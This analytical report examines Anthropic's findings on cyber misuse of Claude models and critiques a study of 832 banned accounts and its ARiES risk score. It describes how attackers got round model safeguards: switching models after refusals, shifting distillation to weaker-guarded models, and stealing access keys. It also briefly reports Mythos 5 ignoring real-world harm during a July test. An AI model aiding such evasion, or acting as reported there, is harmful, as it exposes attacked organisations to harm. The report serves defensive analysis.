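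The main counterexample is GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking group that automated its search for unknown flaws. Its members included two undergraduates. One workflow, aimed at network appliances, found more than a dozen possible flaws in one month. In separate research on a major security product, the group found several more and confirmed them in its own lab. It also tried to use exploits against government organisations' appliances.

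Anthropic did not report how many of the dozen or more possible flaws proved real, or whether the group used any of them to get into a victim's network. Even a few real ones would be serious, because one flaw in a widely used appliance can expose every organisation that runs it.

GTG-50029, a lone French-speaking activist, used Claude to develop an exploit for an undocumented flaw in the website software WordPress, and it worked on at least four victims' sites. Anthropic still wrote that no operation depended on an entirely novel technique. It presumably meant a new type of attack, since the flaw was new.

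The cases may understate the danger from exploits. An attacker can keep an exploit and use it later without Claude, so Anthropic would not see the attack, whereas a stolen password can lead to a breach within hours. Investigators may also miss an attacker's search for flaws because it resembles ordinary security work.

The Frontier Red Team puts more weight on finding vulnerabilities, most visibly through Project Glasswing. Tom's Hardware's *CyberCartel hacking gang used Claude and Grok AI agents to automate attacks* reports that security teams rushed to fix thousands of flaws that Mythos had identified. This emphasis conflicts less with the kill-chain claim than it seems to, because the two teams have looked at different models. The attackers in the September hacking cases used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, while the strongest warnings about exploits concern the Mythos class. The kill-chain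 claim describes the attacks Anthropic found up to August 2026 well, but it is a much weaker guide to what attackers would do with a Mythos-class model. GTG-10007 is a reason to expect exploits to become more important.

### No reported cyber misuse of Fable or Mythos

Anthropic wrote that it had found no malicious cyber activity on Claude Fable or Mythos, and mentioned the safeguards that limit harmful cyber work. This statement covers misuse by users, not Mythos 5's own conduct in the UK AI Security Institute's July test. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic called that conduct severe.

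The best evidence that the safeguards work comes from a case that Anthropic classified as illicit distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs without permission. Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, tried to extract Fable's cyber capabilities and gave up on Fable after the safeguards degraded its attempts. But its staff continued the campaign on Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, because they judged the safeguards there to be weaker. The case is also limited as evidence about hackers, because Zhipu needed answers in bulk and a hacker might need to get past the safeguards only once.

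Restricted access is a better explanation for Mythos than for Fable. Most criminals could not open a Mythos account, so they would have had to steal access. GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal who had attacked hotel booking platforms, tried to get access to a pre-release Claude model. The actor stole access keys from an AI vendor, attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days, and tried more than a dozen ways to reach the model, all of which failed. Anthropic did not name the model, so it may not have been in the Mythos class. The case still shows that some criminals want early access and that the controls stopped a persistent one.

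People also had little time to misuse Fable. The report covers activity that Anthropic disrupted up to August 2026, less than 12 weeks after Fable's release. The Chinese actor in the August 2025 report had used Claude for nine months. A similar campaign using Fable could still have been under way when Anthropic published its findings.

An outside firm may also have found misuse of Claude before Anthropic stopped it. In October 2026 Straiker, a security startup, reported that a group called CyberCartel had used Claude, Grok and the Chinese model Kimi against more than 400 financial targets in Latin America. Infobae's *Investigan a un grupo vinculado con México que usó Claude y Grok* (2026) reports that, according to Straiker, Anthropic had revoked a compromised credential. It cautions that the accusations and the extent of the damage need independent corroboration.

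Another explanation is that attackers may not need Mythos, since CyberCartel does not seem to have used it. The Information's *How Bank Hackers Got Claude to Do Their Dirty Work* presented the case as the kind of attack security professionals had expected after the Mythos announcement, but the group evidently managed with other models. When one model refused a request, the group reportedly tried another.

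Fable 5 passes certain cyber requests to Claude Opus 4.8, which complicates how Anthropic counts misuse of Fable. If an attacker starts on Fable and gets an answer from Opus, it is unclear which model Anthropic would record.

Restricted access is probably the main reason no misuse of Mythos has been reported. The lack of reported misuse of Fable could be due to its safeguards, the short time it has been available, missed detection or attackers' satisfaction with older models, and the published evidence isn't enough to separate these explanations. Anthropic could narrow them down by publishing how many malicious cyber requests it blocked on Fable, or the rates of detected misuse on Fable and Opus over the same weeks.

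## The study of 832 banned accounts

In June 2026, Guru and colleagues investigated what most attackers use Claude for by analysing 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. Individual cases can't answer that question. Their study is the clearest published link between the two teams because it analyses misuse investigations and appeared on the Frontier Red Team's blog.

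### Whose study was it?

One of the three authors, Jacob Klein, is Anthropic's head of threat intelligence. According to his RSA Conference speaker profile, his team also looks for new ways to evade Anthropic's safeguards. The team therefore does some testing of its own, though of the safeguards rather than the model's capabilities.

The study does not list a team for Kyla Guru or Alex Moix. TechCongress' *Alex Moix* lists his earlier work at the US National Security Agency and on detecting state hackers at Slack. That background would suit threat intelligence, but it doesn't show which team he is on at Anthropic.

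Anthropic found the accounts through automated safeguards and Threat Intelligence investigations. *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, called the project a threat intelligence report. That description fits the data better than some press coverage, such as AI Productivity's *What Anthropic's Red Team Found Analyzing 832 Malicious AI Accounts*, which credited the Frontier Red Team with the whole project. The Frontier Red Team may have helped with the analysis, but its only recorded contribution is providing the place of publication.

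### From a banned account to a risk score

The 832 accounts are a subset of those Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, chosen because there was enough detail to identify the attackers' techniques. The researchers summarized each account's activity, extracted the techniques from the summary and matched them to version 18 of MITRE ATT&CK. This gave 13,873 observations, covering 482 distinct techniques and all 14 tactics.

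As with Anthropic's earlier count of tactics, drafting a script is enough to count, so an observation does not mean that an attack worked.

The authors then gave each account an AI Risk Enablement Score (ARiES) from 0 to 100 and displayed the techniques and scores in an interactive map called the LLM ATT&CK Navigator. ARiES has three components. The last column of the table uses an invented example of a person who clearly means harm and gets working malware from Claude but has no known victim.

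| Component | Maximum | What it covers | Illustrative account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | 35 | Clear intent, technical skill, intelligence on the actor, attempts to avoid detection | 28 |
| Vulnerability | 35 | How far the model can enable the harm, and how risky the interface is | 28 |
| Impact | 30 | Actual or potential consequences, as judged by classifiers and investigators | 0 |
| Total | 100 | | 56 |

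Traditional risk formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact. For the malware writer, that would give 0.8 × 0.8 × 0 = 0, so the account would drop out of the ranking until it caused harm. Adding the three components keeps its score at 56. The drawback is that a second account with 20, 20 and 16 points would also score 56, even though it had done some damage. Guru and colleagues accept this trade-off, and say that the score measures how concerning a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

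Despite its name, ARiES does not measure uplift, because it doesn't compare attackers who use AI with attackers who work without it. Technical skill raises the score, even though a skilled hacker may well need Claude less than a beginner does. The study sometimes treats a high score as evidence of high uplift, which the formula doesn't support.

### What attackers wanted from Claude

Most of the 832 actors wanted help preparing attacks. Claude was used by 560 of them (67.3%) to develop malware, and by 64.7% to disguise files or code so that security software wouldn't recognise them. More than half wanted to disable or get round security tools. Only 54 actors (6.5%) used Claude for lateral movement. Attacks on Windows directory services and cloud systems, which are common in real intrusions, were also comparatively rare.

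These requests overlap only partly with Anthropic's capability tests. Cybench and CyberGym mostly test the ability to find and exploit flaws, yet 84.4% of the actors used Claude for some form of defence evasion, more than for any other tactic. Irregular's private challenges did include evasion, which brings them closer to what attackers ask for. But a Cybench score is a poor guide to how much a model helps with the most common kinds of misuse, and a model could become much more useful to malware writers without solving more Cybench challenges.

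Tests and cases seem to agree better on lateral movement. Claude had needed the Incalmo toolkit to spread through a simulated network, and few of the banned users had Claude spread through a real one. This is weak confirmation, because many of the users may never have got into a network, and others may have had ordinary tools for spreading through it.

Anthropic gave the telecoms company Verizon an earlier version of the dataset, covering 793 actors, for the *2026 DBIR* (2026), Verizon's annual report on data breaches. To gauge how unusual the techniques were, Verizon counted the known malicious programs and hacking tools that already used each one. The median was 55, and fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique with one known example or none. Verizon concluded that AI was mainly helping attackers automate and scale up familiar methods. It acknowledged that the data could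 not reveal entirely new techniques, because Anthropic had sorted everything into an existing catalogue.

Verizon also had records of actual breaches. Phishing made up 44% of the AI-assisted techniques for getting into a system, but its share of break-ins had barely changed in several years. AI may be making phishing messages easier to write without making them more successful. The comparison is rough because the breach records ran from October 2024 to November 2025, as Verizon notes, and phishing could have grown while its share stayed stable if other methods grew just as fast. Still, the comparison is a reason not to treat the number of requests as a measure of harm.

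### Skill, breadth and GTG-1002

Security teams often judge attackers by their technical skill and the range of techniques they use. Guru and colleagues found that both were only weakly correlated with ARiES. Skill had a correlation of 0.28 with the rest of the score, and the number of techniques had a correlation of 0.27 with the score. Squaring these figures shows that skill accounts for about 8% of the variation in risk and the number of techniques for about 7%. Anthropic's summary of the study, *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), adds that the least skilled actors used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20.

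These correlations may be lower than among attackers in general. The sample includes only people Anthropic had caught and had detailed evidence on, so the most careful experts are probably missing. The skill grades are also uncertain because Claude assigned them from users' prompts and tool use, where it can be hard to tell what the person knew from what the model supplied.

Help Net Security's headline, *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks*, is the most dramatic reading of the study. The study reported that more low- and mid-skill actors were using models in live operations in the second half of the year, but it gave no count of them. Also, a beginner who asks for help with 16 techniques hasn't necessarily carried out any of them.

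The choice of interface made no statistically detectable difference to risk, even though ARiES gives more points for agentic coding tools and programmatic access than for ordinary chat. The difference in points may be small, or the chat users may have scored higher on something else. About 80% of the actors misused Claude Code, which also left relatively few others for comparison.

GTG-1002, the group behind the 2025 espionage campaign, scored the maximum of 100. It used 30 techniques, compared with 16 for the median actor, but several low-risk actors used more than 30. The authors instead attribute the group's score to the scaffolding it used to orchestrate the attack.

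The score doesn't establish that this is why the campaign was dangerous, though the explanation is believable. ARiES has no separate component for orchestration. To reach 100, an actor needs full marks for threat, vulnerability and impact, and GTG-1002 presumably earned many of its points through its state backing and government victims. A better test would compare actors with similar aims and victims but different scaffolding, but only one actor scored 100, so there is no such comparison.

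### Did attackers become more dangerous?

In the study's most widely quoted result, the share of actors at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that AI users are moving towards riskier operations, but concede that better detection may have contributed to the rise.

Detection changed during the study. In November 2025, in the study's second six months, Anthropic announced that it had expanded its detection and developed better classifiers after the GTG-1002 campaign. Classifiers affect the result both by helping determine which accounts Anthropic finds and by supplying part of the impact score. Verizon describes Anthropic's risk rating as also including the number of detection hits. If more hits raise the rating, a more sensitive detector would make the same attacker look riskier.

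The selection of accounts could have the same effect. An attacker who runs a long operation through Claude Code leaves more detail than one who asks a few questions in a chat window, and so is more likely to enter the sample. If such users became more common in the sample, its average risk would rise even if the mix of all malicious users stayed the same.

Verizon reported that fewer than 1% of its 793 actors, at most seven, were rated high or critical. Nearly all of the increase in the "medium or above" group must therefore be movement from low to medium. The study's text does not give the scores that separate the tiers, so readers can't tell whether actors became a lot riskier or whether many of them rose only a few points, enough to reach the medium tier.

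The techniques changed much less than the ratings. The median was 16 in both halves, and the authors write that the most common techniques and their frequency were fairly stable. Some techniques did shift in the direction they describe. Looking up accounts inside a compromised system rose 8.9% and automated data theft rose 6.2%, while phishing fell 8.6%.

The authors say the growth was concentrated among actors who used AI for lateral movement, stealing stored credentials and planting web shells (hidden programs for controlling a server). Lateral movement alone can't explain much of the growth. If the two halves had equal numbers of actors, which the authors do not state, the rise would be about 94 more actors at medium risk or above, but only 54 used Claude for lateral movement in the whole year.

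The rise probably reflects some real change, given the shift towards work inside networks, but its size is not a reliable estimate of how much more dangerous attackers became.

The claim that the number of AI-using attackers is growing has much less evidence behind it. A rising share of risky actors doesn't show whether the total is growing, and the authors chose accounts for their detail and did not count every attacker. Verizon's version of the dataset covered 11 months and 793 actors, an average of 72 a month, while Anthropic's version added March 2026 and only 39 more actors. This difference doesn't show that attacks fell by half that month, and the dataset is no better at showing an increase.

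### Is the link with lateral movement circular?

Actors who used Claude for lateral movement scored 56.4 on average, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. Guru and colleagues call lateral movement the strongest marker of a high-risk actor. But if the scoring formula gives extra points for lateral movement, the higher average partly reflects the formula's assumption that it signals risk.

The study is ambiguous about how techniques affect an account's score. It says that individual techniques are scored as well as accounts, and that lateral movement and similar activities "carry the highest per-actor risk weight in our scoring". This could mean that those techniques add points to an account, or only that the people who use them have high average scores. The published list of components does not include a technique weight.

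Some circularity is likely on either reading. Someone moving through a live network has usually done more damage, or could do more, than someone still writing malware, so investigators and classifiers would reasonably give them more impact points. The finding then shows that ARiES ranks actors roughly as an experienced investigator would. This is reassuring about the score, but it is not independent evidence that lateral movement predicts harm.

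The study did test for one kind of circularity by removing technical skill from the score. The top six actors kept the same order, and the new ranking of all 832 had a correlation of 0.96 with the original, so skill grades evidently don't drive the ranking. But the two scores share every other component, which makes a close match unsurprising. The check also leaves the impact points in the score, and recalculating the lateral-movement result without them would be more informative.

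### What Anthropic did with the findings

Anthropic says it has updated its classifiers to detect the highest-risk actors and is extending them to techniques associated with high ARiES scores. It is also developing signals for behaviour that ATT&CK does not describe well, such as an AI choosing for itself where to go next in a network. Anthropic is thus using misuse cases directly to improve safeguards, but these changes will complicate any repeat of the study, because classifiers that are better at detecting lateral movement will put more of it into the next dataset even if attackers haven't changed.

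Anthropic now also blocks some requests to its most capable models in real time, including requests for help with ransomware development and mass data theft. Security professionals sometimes need similar help for legitimate reasons, such as analysing malware or checking that an exploit works. The Cyber Verification Program lets them apply for access with fewer blocks. Anthropic originally offered the program free for its Opus and Sonnet models.

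It is hard to say how much of this came from the study. Before the study appeared, a personal blog, jcmunera, described both the automatic blocking and the verification programme in connection with Claude Opus 4.7. The researchers had been collecting cases for months by then, so the findings could have influenced both before publication. Anthropic wrote in the full study that such analyses directly shape how it builds Claude, but in the summary it wrote only that the findings "helped inform" its safeguards. It gave no figures for misuse before and after the changes.

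The programme does fit one of the study's findings. If skill, breadth and interface are weak signs of how dangerous a user is, it makes sense to check who the user is. Anthropic promised in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* to widen the programme and later add Mythos-class models. As described in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, updated in October 2026, the programme has three tiers and covers Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Mythos 5.1. Individuals can apply only for the lowest tier, Defense Access. Red Team Access and Specialized Access are for organisations, and Anthropic reviews each applicant for Specialized Access in depth with the US government. Existing members of Project Glasswing move into Specialized Access, the top tier, without a new review for current models.

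Verification creates a new risk because a criminal who steals a verified account also gets its weaker safeguards. Anthropic requires data retention by default to monitor for misuse, but exempts some organisations. Defense Access users must also stop using API keys, the codes that let software connect to Claude, by 15 December 2026. Until then, their keys expire every seven days, which limits how long a stolen key works.

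Anthropic is also talking to MITRE about adding categories for AI agents that run several stages of an attack. *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign (C0062)* is the entry for the GTG-1002 campaign in version 19 of MITRE's ATT&CK. It lists Claude's searches of user tables under account discovery, the same label a human intruder's searches would get. Defenders can look up each step, but the label doesn't show how little a person had to do.

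None of these changes is to a capability test. The authors list Project Glasswing among the ways they are using the Navigator, but they do not say that the 832 accounts affected which abilities the Frontier Red Team tests. Based on the data, obvious abilities to test would include hiding malware from a working security product and running an attack with scaffolding like GTG-1002's.
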